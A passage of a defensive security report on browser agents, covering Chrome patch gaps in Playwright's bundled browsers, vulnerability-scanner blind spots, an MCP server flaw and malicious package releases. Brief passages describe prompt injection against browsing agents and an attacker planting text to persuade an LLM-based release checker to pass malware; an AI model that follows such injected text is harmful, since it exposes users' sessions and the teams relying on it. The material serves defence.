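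AI has also made finding flaws much faster. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025.

Google now regularly credits AI-assisted bug finding in its Chrome notices. Its October 20 notice credits one critical flaw to an Anthropic researcher assisted by Claude and another to OpenAI's Codex Security. PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws as AI takes bug hunting* reports that the same researcher, Xinyang Ge, found ten of the 21 critical flaws fixed on December 1, although Google did not credit Claude with all ten.

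At least in early 2026, the models found it harder to build an exploit than to find a flaw. According to AI Productivity, Claude's exploit for one Firefox flaw worked in about two of 350 attempts, with the browser's sandbox protections removed. Removing them made the test unrealistic for an ordinary Firefox user, but similar to a container whose browser runs without a sandbox. Newer models are stronger, so the success rate is a poor guide to what an attacker could do at the end of the year.

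PCQuest points out that a longer list of fixes does not necessarily mean Chrome is less secure, because researchers may only be finding more of the flaws that were already there. AI-assisted bug finding mostly helps browsers that update promptly, but an out-of-date browser still has the flaws, and attackers can learn about another one from each new fix.

### How likely is an attack?

Attackers are not known to have exploited most of the flaws Google fixes. Four updates between September 8 and December 1, 2026 fixed 1,025 flaws, including the 213 in Google's notice of November 3. Only one of those flaws, CVE-2026-87491, is on the list of exploited zero-days. A team that ran a browser a few weeks out of date during that period probably came to no harm.

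The low rate is less reassuring than it looks. Google reports the attacks it knows about, usually when it publishes the fix, so later attacks on neglected browsers may never appear in a notice. Severity ratings also don't reliably predict which flaws attackers will exploit. The September 8 notice listed five critical flaws, but the only flaw with a known exploit was rated medium. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, or two if the sandbox is on, and an old browser has hundreds of candidates.

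Many teams rely on containers that they delete after each task. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, has an example that runs Playwright in its own container under an account without administrator rights. Such containers limit the damage well when an agent only reads public pages, because malware disappears with the container and the attacker finds little worth taking.

An attack can do more damage when the agent is logged in to websites. During the task, the attacker's code may be able to reach anything in the container, such as session cookies and the model provider's API key, as well as services on the internal network. A stolen cookie can keep working after the container is gone. Containers also share the host's operating-system kernel, so a kernel flaw can let the code escape the container unless the team adds stronger isolation.

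Attackers may not need a browser exploit, because prompt injection takes less effort and works even against a fully updated browser. This may be why no browser exploit against an agent is publicly known. That could change as models get better at resisting injected instructions and AI makes exploits easier to build. Browser exploits also get around controls that can stop a prompt injection. For example, an agent program can ask its user before sending an email, but malicious code that has copied the session cookie can send one without going through the agent program.

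Updating the browser removes the flaws that Google knows about. Turning on its sandbox also makes it harder to exploit flaws that nobody has reported, such as this year's zero-days, which attackers used before Google fixed them. Running an old browser without a sandbox is hard to justify for an agent that holds valuable sessions and visits the open web, even though attacks may be rare.

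## How far behind does the browser shipped with a framework fall?

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and a running system receiving it. For a bundled browser, it includes the wait for a framework release with a newer browser and the team's delay in installing it. In 2026, the next Playwright release came an average of about three weeks after a Chrome fix. The longest interval between Playwright feature releases was more than two months, during which Google fixed three flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

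### One build per release

Playwright controls Chromium through the DevTools Protocol, and Google changes parts of that protocol as it develops Chrome. A framework also depends on browser behavior that no protocol describes. Playwright's developers therefore choose one Chromium build for each release and test the two together.

A bug in October 2026 shows the kind of problem Playwright's developers try to prevent by testing each release with its own browser build. From Chromium 155 on, the browser aborted some redirected requests to other sites when a program used Playwright to intercept requests. An agent that uses interception to block certain sites could have seen pages fail for no visible reason. According to Releasebot, the fix came in version 1.64.1, a week after 1.64.0. The developers had missed the bug even though they tested 1.64.0 with its own build, Chromium 156. They would have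 had far more of these bugs to find if every user had a different browser.

Each Playwright release is tied to an exact browser build. Running `playwright install` a month later downloads the same build, even if Google has published newer ones. Rebuilding a container image doesn't update the browser either while the lockfile keeps Playwright at the same version, so an image created today can contain a browser from last spring.

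Patch releases, which change only the last part of Playwright's version number, sometimes bring a newer browser. NewReleases' *npm playwright 1.53.1* (2025) lists Chromium 138.0.7204.23, up from 138.0.7204.4 in version 1.53.0. But versions 1.58.1 and 1.58.2, from January 30 and February 6, 2026, kept the same build as 1.58.0. The notes for the four patch releases from April to October 2026 describe bug fixes and mention no new browser. A team therefore can't count on a patch release to fix the browser, but it can list its installed browsers and their versions with `npx playwright install --list`.

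Puppeteer works the same way. It went from 25.0 in May 2026 to 25.11 in September, a faster pace than Playwright's, but not every release includes a new browser. Selenium releases are not tied to one Chrome build, so the patch gap for a team using Selenium depends on how the team maintains the browser on each machine, including those behind a Grid.

### Chrome's schedule

From 2021 until the summer of 2026, Google released a new major version of Chrome every four weeks. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) announced a two-week cycle starting with Chrome 153 on September 8. Since 2023, Google has also published weekly security updates between major versions. For companies that need more time, it offers Extended Stable, a channel that still moves to a new major version every eight weeks.

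About three weeks before a version's general release, Google makes a separate copy of Chrome's code, called a branch, and finishes the version there. Chrome 153 branched on August 17, entered beta on August 19, was due for early release to a small share of users on August 26, and reached general release on September 8. Work on later versions continues in the main code, and fixes made there after the split reach the branch only if developers copy them over.

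The version number shows where a build stands in this process. In 156.0.8078.4, the first number is the major version, 8078 identifies the branch, and the last number rises with each new build on that branch. The two-week schedule puts the branch point for Chrome 156 at about September 28 and its general release at October 20, the day Google released it. By then the build number had reached 156.0.8078.47, so a browser can be "Chrome 156" and still lack fixes that ordinary Chrome 156 users have.

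### Playwright's releases in 2026

The build numbers below come from Playwright's release notes, and most of the dates come from Releasebot. Realtime JSer.info's *Release v1.65.0 · microsoft/playwright* (2026) shows that version 1.65 was out by November 9.

| Playwright | Released in 2026 | Days since the previous feature release | Bundled Chromium | Stable Chrome also tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
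| 1.59 | By April 1 | About 65 | 147.0.7727.15 | 146 |
| 1.60 | May 11 | 40 | 148.0.7778.96 | 147 |
| 1.61 | June 15 | 35 | 149.0.7827.55 | 149 |
| 1.62 | July 24 | 39 | 151.0.7922.34 | 151 |
| 1.63 | September 4 | 42 | 153.0.8010.12 | 153 |
| 1.64 | October 7 | 33 | 156.0.8078.4 | 155 |
| 1.65 | By November 9 | 33 at most | 158.0.8127.18 | 157 |

Playwright often ships with a browser slightly ahead of the Chrome version most people have, but the bundled browser then stays at the same version while Chrome moves on. Playwright 1.63 included Chromium 153 four days before the general release of Chrome 153. By October 6, when Chrome 155 was due, the browser in 1.63 was two major versions behind. Playwright 1.64 came out the next day with Chromium 156, thirteen days before Google released Chrome 156 to everyone.

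A gap of five or six weeks between Playwright releases covered one or two major versions of Chrome before September 2026 and now covers two or three. Playwright's release pace has hardly changed, so its bundled browser falls more versions behind than before, even for a team that updates immediately.

The other two bundled browsers are harder to judge by version number. All four Playwright releases from 1.55 to 1.58 list WebKit 26.0, but Playwright patches and builds WebKit itself, so later releases could contain newer code under the same number. Only the build's source would show whether it includes a particular Apple fix.

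### How long a fix waits

Suppose that Google publishes a Chrome fix on a random day. Playwright versions 1.61 to 1.64 came out 39, 42 and 33 days apart. A fix published during the 42-day interval waits between 0 and 42 days for the next release, or 21 on average. Longer intervals count for more in the overall average because more fixes fall within them. The formula is the sum of the squared intervals divided by twice their sum:

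(39² + 42² + 33²) ÷ (2 × (39 + 42 + 33)) = 4,374 ÷ 228 ≈ 19 days

Adding the year's three earlier intervals of 65, 40 and 35 days raises the average to a little over 22 days. A team that updates its packages on the same day every month adds about 15 more days on average, for a total of 34 if the three earlier intervals are left out. In the worst case, a fix published just after a Playwright release would take more than 70 days to reach that team's agents.

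The real wait can be longer or shorter than this. Playwright's developers have to choose a browser build some days before each release, so a fix that Google publishes in between usually waits for the following release. But a bundled beta build can already contain fixes that Chrome's ordinary users get later.

Some fixes wait much longer than the average. Google fixed the year's first exploited zero-day, CVE-2026-2441, in mid-February, according to IBTimes Australia. The newest Playwright release at the time, 1.58.2, had a browser build from January, and the next release did not come until about April 1. For about six weeks, a team that installed every regular Playwright release on the day it came out was therefore running a browser that almost certainly had the February flaw. That browser probably also had the two zero-days that Google fixed in March.

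In September, Google released Chrome 153 to all users as build 153.0.8010.36, with 230 fixes, including one for the exploited flaw CVE-2026-87491. Playwright 1.63 had come out four days earlier with build 153.0.8010.12. If Google added that fix between the two builds, Playwright users had to wait until October 7 for it. A check that compared only major versions would have missed the difference, because both builds are version 153.

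### What Playwright 1.64 lacked

Google published six Chrome updates, with 686 fixes in all, roughly between the releases of Playwright 1.64 and 1.65. Playwright 1.64 already included some of these fixes when it was released.

| Chrome update | Version | Fixes | Critical | Already in Playwright 1.64's build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early October | 155.0.8059.79 | 37 | 7 | Up to about 17 |
| Some days later | 155.0.8059.84 | 10 | 1 | Up to 3 |
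| October 20 | 156.0.8078.47 | 353 | 6 | Probably many |
| October 27 | 156.0.8078.73 | 52 | At least 2 | None |
| Around the end of October | 156.0.8078.79 | 21 | 1 | None |
| November 3 | 157.0.8103.38 | 213 | 7 | Few, if any |

Google's notices for the two Chrome 155 updates give the date each flaw was reported. The update with 37 fixes came out no earlier than October 6, when the last of its flaws were reported. All seven of its critical flaws, and the one critical flaw in the next update, were reported on or after September 30. By then Google had already split the code for Chrome 156 into its own branch, so Playwright's build could include those fixes only if developers had copied them to that branch before the branch's fourth build. That is very unlikely, especially for the flaws reported on October 5 and 6.

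Of the 47 fixes in the two updates, 27 are for flaws reported after September 28, one is for a flaw reported that day, and 19 are for flaws reported earlier, including one in March. Google could have fixed those 19 in the main code before the split, in which case Playwright's build would have had them.

The large update of October 20 is different because a new major version brings together fixes from a long period. ASCII.jp's *Google Chromeに350件以上の脆弱性 最新版にアップデートを* lists 353 fixes, of which 6 are critical, 61 high, 197 medium and 89 low. According to Clubic's *Chrome : Google corrige cette fois plus de 350 failles de sécurité*, most of the reports date from 2026, but a few go back to 2018. Playwright's build already had the fixes that were in the main code by late September, so its users got them almost two weeks before ordinary Chrome users did. The build did not have the fix for a critical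 flaw in WebRTC, the component for audio and video calls, because that flaw was reported on October 15, eight days after the release of Playwright 1.64.

The next two updates came from the same branch as Playwright's build, and their fixes arrived long after the branch's fourth build. ASCII.jp's *Google Chrome、52件の脆弱性を修正 早めの更新を* reports 52 fixes for October 27. Sada El-Balad's *جوجل تطلق تحديثاً أمنياً طارئاً لمتصفح "كروم 156" لسد 21 ثغرة أمنية* describes the 21 fixes that followed as the third batch within a week. The critical flaw among those 21 was in MediaStream, the component that handles camera, microphone and video streams.

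Soha's *Google Chrome có thay đổi quan trọng* reports that some of the 213 flaws fixed in the November 3 update could let an attacker run code outside the sandbox. These fixes were new in Chrome 157, so a build of Chrome 156 from more than a month earlier would have had few, if any, of them.

By that day, a team that had installed Playwright 1.64 as soon as it came out was missing about 300 published fixes. At least nine were for critical flaws: the eight from early October and the one in WebRTC. The total somewhat overstates the danger, because some of the flaws are in parts that an agent on a Linux server doesn't use, such as Chrome's installer, updater or Android graphics code. Flaws in V8, PDF handling and media playback do matter to an agent, because a web page can reach all three.

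Playwright 1.65 replaced the old build with Chromium 158, which put it ahead of most Chrome users again. Google's *Chrome Releases* (2026) lists an early stable release for desktop on November 4, the day after the general release of Chrome 157. Capital's *Google Chrome elimină 213 probleme de securitate* (2026) identifies this early release as Chrome 158, for a small percentage of users.

That lead was brief. On November 9, Google fixed the year's eighth exploited zero-day. Realtime JSer.info had listed Playwright 1.65 that morning, Japanese time, so the release came before the fix. Google removed the feature behind the flaw from Chrome on November 17, the date Chrome 158 was due. If Playwright's copy of Chromium 158 already lacked that feature, it was safe from this flaw, but a team would have to test the build to find out.

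### An agent product 16 versions behind

Few people have measured how old the browsers in agent products are. Ukani and colleagues did so in a 2025 study of eight products: ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner, Browserbase's Director, Perplexity's Comet, Amazon's Nova Act, Browser Use, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and Claude for Chrome. They sent each agent to a web page that displays information about its visitor and read the browser's version from the User-Agent, a line of text that a browser sends with every request. This method works on commercial products whose code is not public, and a team can use it to check its own agent.

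On September 19, 2025, Director was running Chromium 124, 16 major versions out of date. Ukani and colleagues cite a public database that listed 340 CVEs for that version. They found no other product with a browser old enough to count as a vulnerability. By November 13, Director was running a current version of Chromium.

At four weeks per version, Director's browser was more than a year old. The same 16 versions would take only about 32 weeks on the new schedule, so counts of major versions from before and after September 2026 aren't comparable.

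Director runs its browser on Browserbase's servers, so its users couldn't have updated it themselves. They probably had no reason to suspect a problem, because an old browser can load most pages normally. The study doesn't report how long Director had been using Chromium 124, or whether anyone attacked it.

The test is limited because it covers each product on only one day, and because a browser's operator can set the User-Agent to any text. According to Cloudflare's changelog, when the company moved its hosted service to Chrome 152, it also changed the default User-Agent of one feature, which had until then reported Chrome 119. That text had probably stayed the same through several browser upgrades. A User-Agent can therefore make a browser look older or newer than it is. On a machine that the team controls, getting the version from the browser program itself is more reliable.

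The test also looked for badly outdated browsers, so it could not detect smaller delays. Anthropic's container for Claude Computer Use came with Firefox 128.10.1esr, from a release line that gets security fixes for longer than Mozilla's ordinary versions. However, a copy inside a container image stays the same until someone updates the image.

### Other ways to get a browser

A team can use a different browser with the same framework. The Chrome already installed on the machine usually has the smallest patch gap. On Windows and macOS it updates itself, although Google says in its notices that each update reaches users over the following days or weeks. A long-running agent also has to restart its browser to get the fix. On Linux, Chrome's updates normally come through the system's package manager. Chrome installed in a container falls behind as a bundled browser does, unless the team rebuilds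 the image with a fresh copy.

If a team uses the Chrome installed on the machine, the browser can change before the framework is ready for it. Playwright's release notes for 1.64 list Chrome 155 as the stable version its developers tested. Google released Chrome 156 two weeks later and Chrome 157 two weeks after that. By then, a team using the installed Chrome was running a combination that the notes do not list. The redirect bug, which affected every version from 155 on, is an example of what can go wrong. For an agent that visits the open web, this risk seems easier to accept than an old browser, because someone usually notices the errors from a broken agent, whereas a missing security fix produces no errors.

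Extended Stable changes less often and still receives security updates, but Google's two October notices for this channel cover only Windows and Mac, so it doesn't help with agents on Linux servers. The notices also show that fixes can take longer to arrive. Of the seven critical flaws fixed in the Chrome 155 update with 37 fixes, the first Extended Stable update fixed three and the next fixed a fourth. Neither fixed the other three. Chrome 152, the version then in Extended Stable, may never have had those flaws, or Google may not yet have finished adapting the fixes to the older code.

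Mason and Ravichandran call the two-week version "the most secure choice" and recommend it for most of a company's users. They describe Extended Stable as an option for customers who can't keep up with the faster cycle. Extended Stable makes sense for an agent on Windows that works with a few internal sites and would take a lot of work to retest every two weeks.

With a hosted browser, the provider handles updates and related maintenance. When Cloudflare moved to Chrome 152, for example, it also removed distrusted certificate authorities from its browsers. This saves customers work, but they depend on the provider's schedule. Director, the one badly outdated product in the study by Ukani and colleagues, was a hosted service. Customers should ask which browser version the provider runs and how soon it updates after a Chrome release, and then check the answer from time to time.

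Some agent libraries select the browser automatically, as Browser Use did when it preferred an installed Chrome to Playwright's Chromium. Ukani and colleagues found neither browser badly out of date, but the two have different patch gaps even when every machine uses the same lockfile. A developer's laptop may have last week's fixes while the production server won't get them until the next Playwright release. A team that tests on laptops would not notice the difference, so it is safer to name the browser explicitly in the agent's configuration.

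## What do vulnerability scanners catch, and what do they miss?

A vulnerability scanner lists the software components in a project or on a machine and looks each one up in databases of published flaws. It normally doesn't analyze the components' code, so it can report a flaw only if it has found the component, someone has published the flaw, and the database identifies the component by a matching name and version. Any of these conditions can fail for a browser agent.

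### How a scanner finds a match

A scanner first builds an inventory of software components from lockfiles, the manifests of installed packages and the operating system's package records. Some scanners also recognize individual program files. Many can save the inventory as an SBOM (software bill of materials), a machine-readable list of components that a team can later check against newer vulnerability data.

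Next, the scanner compares names and versions with advisories. An advisory for an open-source package usually gives the registry, the package name and a range of versions. OSV's copy of the GitHub advisory for CVE-2025-59288, the flaw in Playwright's Mac installers, covers the npm package `playwright` in every version before 1.55.1, so a scanner that finds version 1.54.0 reports the flaw. Software from outside the package registries needs another kind of name. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, uses CPE identifiers, which combine a vendor and a product, such as `google:chrome`.

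Some matches are uncertain, so a scanner has to balance false alarms against missed flaws. Trivy's default "precise" mode reduces false alarms but may miss some flaws, while its "comprehensive" mode catches more flaws but may raise more false alarms. The scanner then ranks its findings, usually by severity.

Lockfile scanners, such as GitLab's Dependency Scanning, check a project's source code. Image scanners, such as Grype and Docker Scout, check a finished container image. Trivy does both. According to its *Node.js* documentation page, it parses lockfiles in a repository, but in an image it finds each installed package's `package.json` and extracts only the name, version and license. Services such as Socket's use a different method to inspect packages for malicious behavior.

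Trivy leaves development dependencies out of its lockfile results unless the user asks for them. Many projects list Playwright as a development dependency because developers know it as a testing tool. If an agent project lists it that way, a default repository scan won't report Playwright's vulnerabilities. A scan of the image can report them if the package is installed there.

### What scanners find in an agent's deployment

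The table applies the tools' documentation to the main parts of a deployment.

| Part | Lockfile scan | Image scan |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright or Puppeteer package | Found, unless listed as a development dependency | Found |
| Chrome in a cache folder | Missed | Grype looks for a file named `chrome`; Trivy may skip it |
| Chrome's separate headless program | Missed | Probably missed by Grype's rule for `chrome` |
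| MCP server started with `@latest` | Missed | Missed if it downloads after the scan |
| Selenium server, a Java archive | Missed | Found by Trivy |
| Unofficial fork | Found under its own name | Found under its own name |

Grype gets its inventory from Syft, another Anchore tool. Anchore's *Binary* lists the program files that Syft can recognize without help from a package manager. If Syft finds a file named `chrome` and can read its version, it records the product as `google:chrome`, and Grype can check that version against NVD. This should work for the full browser that Puppeteer or Playwright puts in a cache folder. Both frameworks can also install `chrome-headless-shell`, a smaller program that runs without a window. The rule does not appear to cover that file name, so an image that contains only the smaller program could pass the scan with an old browser inside.

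A newer list from Anchore adds a rule for Firefox. The *Binary* page has none for WebKit, the third browser in Playwright's default installation.

Trivy is less useful for this purpose. Trivy's *Vulnerability Scanning* says that it focuses on packages from official operating-system vendors and may skip third-party ones. Trivy's earlier wording ruled out support for third-party and self-compiled binaries. In GitLab's *Trivy does not detect or scan manually downloaded/installed binaries*, a customer complained in 2024 that Trivy missed programs that teams had downloaded by hand, including copies of Node.js, while Grype found them. The complaint is two years old, so a team should test its current version of Trivy on an image with a known old browser.

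Even when a scanner recognizes the browser, it can miss flaws because it compares version numbers. NVD typically lists a Chrome flaw as affecting all versions before the one in which Google announced the fix. Playwright 1.64 included Chromium 156.0.8078.4, an early build from the Chrome 156 branch. Soon afterwards, Google fixed 47 flaws in two updates to Chrome 155. Because 156 is higher than 155, a scanner would flag none of the 47 in Playwright's build, although the build almost certainly lacked the fixes for the eight critical ones.

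The same comparison also produces false alarms. Google announced 353 fixes with version 156.0.8078.47, which is higher than the version number of Playwright's build. A scanner that follows those version ranges would report all 353 flaws, including the many that Google's developers had fixed before the branch began, and would still miss eight critical flaws. No scanner setting corrects this, because the version number doesn't show which fixes developers copied to the branch. Moving to a build from Google's current stable release fixes the problem, because the ranges in the databases refer to those releases.

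Scanning an image before deployment could miss browser vulnerabilities because the browser has not been installed yet. An unofficial Playwright MCP server by ExecuteAutomation has installed missing browsers on first use since December 2025, according to its release notes. Playwright's own MCP server and Selenium Manager can also download browsers at run time. Installing the browser while building the image lets a scanner find it.

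The Selenium server is a single Java archive (JAR) file. BoostSecurity's *Supported Languages*, which documents Trivy's coverage, shows that Trivy reads JAR files in container images but not in source repositories. Trivy can list the libraries in a Rust program, such as Selenium Manager, only if the developers built it with `cargo-auditable`, which embeds the list in the file. Without that list, an image scan would miss a flaw like the one in Selenium Manager's `time` library.

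A vulnerability scanner can find an open, fully updated Selenium Grid and report no flaws, even though any stranger could take it over. Comparing version numbers can't reveal the Firefox route into an open Grid, because the developers consider it a feature and no version fixes it. A port scan from outside the network would show that the Grid is exposed.

### Forks and copies under other names

A fork has its own package name and version numbers, so advisories for the original don't match it. For example, Cloudflare publishes a fork of Playwright's MCP server as `@cloudflare/playwright-mcp`. The version number of a fork, such as Cloudflare's fork of Puppeteer, doesn't reliably indicate which fixes it contains. Pkg Stats' *tidalhq-playwright-mcp-patch* lists a repackaged MCP server at version 0.0.7-patch.3. If that number reflects the official release it copied, it predates the fix for CVE-2025-9611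 by more than thirty versions. A scanner that looks only for `@playwright/mcp` would report nothing for this package.

Some database publishers look for copies of vulnerable code. Sonatype, a company that sells dependency analysis, lists other npm packages as affected by the Mac installer flaw, including `@actioncrew/ts-test-runner`, presumably because they contain Playwright's code. OSV also links 44 advisories from Chainguard, a supplier of container images, to the same flaw. A scanner that uses such data can find more copies, but another scanner might produce a much shorter list for the same project.

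### How long scanners missed the MCP server flaw

Scanners that rely on CVE data had nothing to match for CVE-2025-9611, the DNS rebinding flaw in Playwright's MCP server, until 82 to 120 days after Microsoft released a fix. The newest version on September 9, 2025 was 0.0.37, according to NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.29*, and version 0.0.43 came out on about October 17, according to NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.43*. Microsoft therefore released the fixed version, 0.0.40, between those dates, but the CVE record did not appear until January 7, 2026. Leitschuh's technical description of the flaw was already public for the last 51 days before the record appeared.

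The databases caught up within hours on January 7. The official CVE record appeared at 04:24 UTC and GitHub's advisory at 12:31. GitHub sends automatic alerts only for reviewed advisories, and it completed its review of this one at 20:02, according to GCVE. The CVE record had no CPE identifier until March 5, according to OpenCVE, a site that tracks changes to CVE records.

That identifier is for Microsoft Playwright in versions below 0.0.40. But 0.0.40 is a version of the MCP package. The Playwright library has been on version 1.x since 2020, so none of its 1.x releases can match. OSV's automatic conversion of the record could not link 0.0.40 to Playwright's source code, and it lists the version range as "unresolved". OSV also carries GitHub's advisory, so its users still get a match for the MCP package.

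GitHub's advisory lists only `@playwright/mcp`, so a project with an older `playwright` release could contain the faulty server code without triggering an alert. Snyk's data covers that case. Mend, another scanner company, lists Playwright's source repository as affected from version 1.23.2 up to 1.56.0. That range starts too early, because version 1.23 dates from 2022, two years before the Model Context Protocol came out.

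Since version 1.62, a team can run the MCP server from the main Playwright package without installing `@playwright/mcp`. An advisory for a future flaw in the server would have to list both packages to reach every user. Listing `playwright` would also alert the many teams that use it only for tests and never start the server.

Debian's security tracker marks CVE-2025-9611 as "NOT-FOR-US: Microsoft", meaning Debian doesn't ship the affected software. Trivy uses this tracker to check Debian systems, so if a team installs the MCP server from npm in a Debian-based image, a scan of only the operating-system packages will not report the flaw. A scan that includes the image's npm packages can report it.

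Some fixes may never get a CVE number. NewReleases' *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.76* lists, among bug fixes from June 2026, new checks against path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside the intended folder. The notes don't show whether anyone could have exploited the missing checks. Without an advisory, a scanner treats the versions before and after this fix the same.

### Which alerts matter

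A scanner can correctly flag a flaw that may not matter in a given deployment, such as the Mac installer flaw. According to Docker Scout, the faulty scripts are in `playwright-core`, which has the same contents on every operating system. A Linux container with Playwright 1.55.0 therefore includes them, and an image scanner will flag it, even though Playwright runs those scripts only on a Mac.

GitHub's data flags unaffected Linux containers, but it can also miss vulnerable installs. Its advisory names `playwright` but not `playwright-core`, which Snyk's *Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature* (2025) lists separately. Most projects install both packages, but a developer who installed only `playwright-core` on a Mac would have had the vulnerable scripts without getting a GitHub alert.

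| Measure | CVE-2025-59288, Mac installers | CVE-2025-9611, MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 5.3 or 8.7 | 7.2 or 8.8 |
| EPSS estimate | 0.06% to 0.22% | 0.14% to 0.84% |
| On the US known-exploited list | No | No |
| Public evidence of exploitation, per the US agency CISA | None | Proof of concept only |
| When the flaw is reachable | Someone installs regular Chrome or Edge through Playwright on a Mac | Someone runs the server with a port open |

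A CVSS score depends on who calculates it, as the two scores for the installer flaw show. Red Hat explains that scores can differ because vendors package and build the same component differently. For the MCP flaw, GitLab gives 8.8 using version 3.1 of the formula, and VulnCheck gives 7.2 using version 4.0, although both assume limited harm to confidentiality and integrity and serious harm to availability. A rule that requires a fix within days for any score above 8 would apply to both flaws, one or neither, depending on the scanner's data.

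Both flaws have EPSS scores under 1%. Snyk lists the installer flaw at 0.06%, in the 18th percentile, meaning it ranks above 18% of all flaws. Exploit Intel, another vulnerability site, lists it at 0.22% but only in the 11.8th percentile. The higher score has the lower rank because scores change over time, so a fixed cutoff can mean different things at different times.

A low EPSS score is also weaker evidence that a flaw like the one in the MCP server is unlikely to be exploited. EPSS draws on signs of attack that researchers collect partly through internet sensors. These sensors would rarely record a DNS rebinding attack, because it reaches a local server through the victim's browser.

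Known-exploited lists contain only flaws that attackers have used. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, maintains the best-known one. According to OpenCVE, neither CVE-2025-59288 nor CVE-2025-9611 is on CISA's list. These lists are most useful for the browser, because attackers regularly exploit new Chrome flaws. But a scanner that doesn't recognize the bundled browser can't match it to the list, so it may rank a minor package flaw first and leave out a Chrome zero-day.

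Reachability, or whether the vulnerable code can run in a given deployment, separates these two flaws better than any score. A team running a Linux server can close the installer alert after checking that no Mac uses the same project. The MCP alert is urgent for a developer who runs an old server on a port while browsing the web, but it matters little for an agent that communicates with the server through standard input and output.

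Some scanners estimate reachability by tracing which functions a program calls. This helps with a library such as `ws`, whose server code a team may never use. It would help less with the Mac scripts, which someone runs from the command line rather than from the agent's program. It is almost no help with the browser, because the web page determines which browser code runs.

### Why a new malicious release passes

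A CVE scan can't catch a malicious release of a trusted package before anyone notices it, because no advisory exists yet. The scanner finds the right name and the newest version number. If a team had scanned its project during the five hours when LiteLLM's malicious versions were available, the scan would have found nothing wrong with them and might even have shown the previous version as outdated.

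Vulnerability databases add malicious releases after someone reports them, so a later scan can find machines that still have those releases installed. By then the code may have run, and the developer may have upgraded, in which case the current lockfile would no longer list the bad version. An SBOM saved at the time would show whether the team had installed it.

Other tools examine what a release does. Socket's automated tools flagged the malicious `jscrambler` release within minutes, and they also found the Mac installer flaw by examining Playwright's code. A CVE scanner could report that flaw only after Microsoft published it.

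Comparing a release with the version before it is a simple form of this method. Desimone built such a tool at Elastic on a Friday afternoon in March 2026 and ran it on a laptop. It works in six steps:

1. It checks npm's and PyPI's public feeds for new releases.
2. It keeps only those from the 15,000 most downloaded packages.
3. It downloads the old and new versions directly from the registry without installing them, so none of their code runs.
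4. It writes a report of the differences between them.
5. It asks a language model whether the changes are malicious.
6. If the model answers yes, it sends an alert to Slack, a messaging service.

The instructions tell the model to look for disguised code, unexpected network connections, abuse of install scripts and attempts to stay on the machine after a restart. Desimone chose a fast, cheap model because the tool had to analyze dozens of releases an hour. The model could read the report but not change any files.

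Desimone developed the instructions using the malicious `telnyx` release, which had appeared that same day with 74 added lines of harmful code. The tool ran over the weekend without a false alarm, then flagged Axios 0.30.4 on Monday night. Axios's own code had not changed, so the comparison could have shown little beyond the new dependency, `plain-crypto-js`. An unfamiliar dependency in a minor update to a very popular package was apparently enough to trigger the alert.

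When Desimone contacted Elastic's security team, it was already responding to an alert from a machine that had installed the package. The team learned from the release comparison how the malware had got there. Software that monitors running machines can therefore also detect such an attack, but only after the malicious code has started.

The tool's record is impressive but short. Desimone had told the model to report only cases it was highly confident about, and warned that the instructions might be fitted too closely to the few examples available. A few days without false alarms also can't show how many malicious releases the tool missed. An attacker who knew about such a check could put text in the package to persuade the model that the change was harmless, much as text on a web page can manipulate an agent. Keeping the model from changing files limits the damage, but the model could still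 be persuaded to pass a malicious release.

The watchlist leaves out much of what has threatened agent developers. Decoys such as `playwrightr` and small add-ons such as `autotel-playwright` are unlikely to be among the 15,000 most popular packages, and a new decoy has no earlier version to compare it with. The tool covers only npm and PyPI, so it would not examine a browser archive on Google's or Microsoft's download servers. A team could apply the method to its own lockfile, including the rarely downloaded packages, and compare each new version with the previous one before accepting it.

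### The scanner is a dependency too

A scanner is itself third-party software, and it often runs in the build system, near the secrets an attacker wants. The poisoned GitHub Action for Trivy could steal credentials because projects ran it where publishing secrets were available. A scanner needs to read the project's files and download its vulnerability database, but it does not need a publishing token. Running it in a separate job without such secrets would have limited the theft, and pinning the action to an exact commit would have kept out later changes.

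A team may also depend on a scanner it didn't choose. BoostSecurity uses Trivy to inventory source code. At the time of the 2024 complaint, GitLab's container scanning used Trivy 0.50.0, although 0.51.1 was available, and the customer reported that the older version missed some flaws in Go programs. A team that uses such a service should check which scanner and version the service runs, as it would for the browser inside its agent.

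## How quickly should a team take an update?

A scanner can detect an outdated component, but it can't determine how soon a team should replace it. Waiting leaves the agent running a browser with publicly known flaws, while installing every release on the day it appears may bring in a poisoned one, or a harmless one that breaks the agent's work. The right delay depends on the component, because the documented poisonings hit packages, while most of the flaws that a web page can reach are in the browser.

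### Where a team can set a cooldown

Under a cooldown, a team installs a new package version only after it has been public for a set time. An update bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot or Mend's Renovate, watches a project's dependencies and opens a pull request (a proposed code change) when a newer version appears. A cooldown delays the request. Package managers, such as npm and pnpm for JavaScript or Astral's uv for Python, also offer a cooldown setting, which makes them skip versions that are too new.

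Most of these settings are recent. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes five JavaScript package managers adding one within six months.

| Tool | Setting | If the team configures nothing | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age`, in days | No delay | Wait, unless the team exempts the package |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge`, in minutes | One day, with exceptions | Wait, unless the team exempts the package or version |
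| uv | `exclude-newer`, such as `"1 week"` | No delay | Wait, unless the team exempts the package |
| Dependabot | `cooldown`, in days | Three days | Proposed at once |
| Renovate | `minimumReleaseAge`, such as `14 days` | No delay, but three days for npm packages in its "best practices" preset | Proposed at once |

Dependabot's default dates from July 2026. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that it covers routine version updates only.

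pnpm's default is weaker than it looks. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, pnpm installs a version less than a day old anyway if no older one fits what the project asks for. If a team writes the same one-day value into its own configuration, pnpm becomes strict and stops with an error instead.

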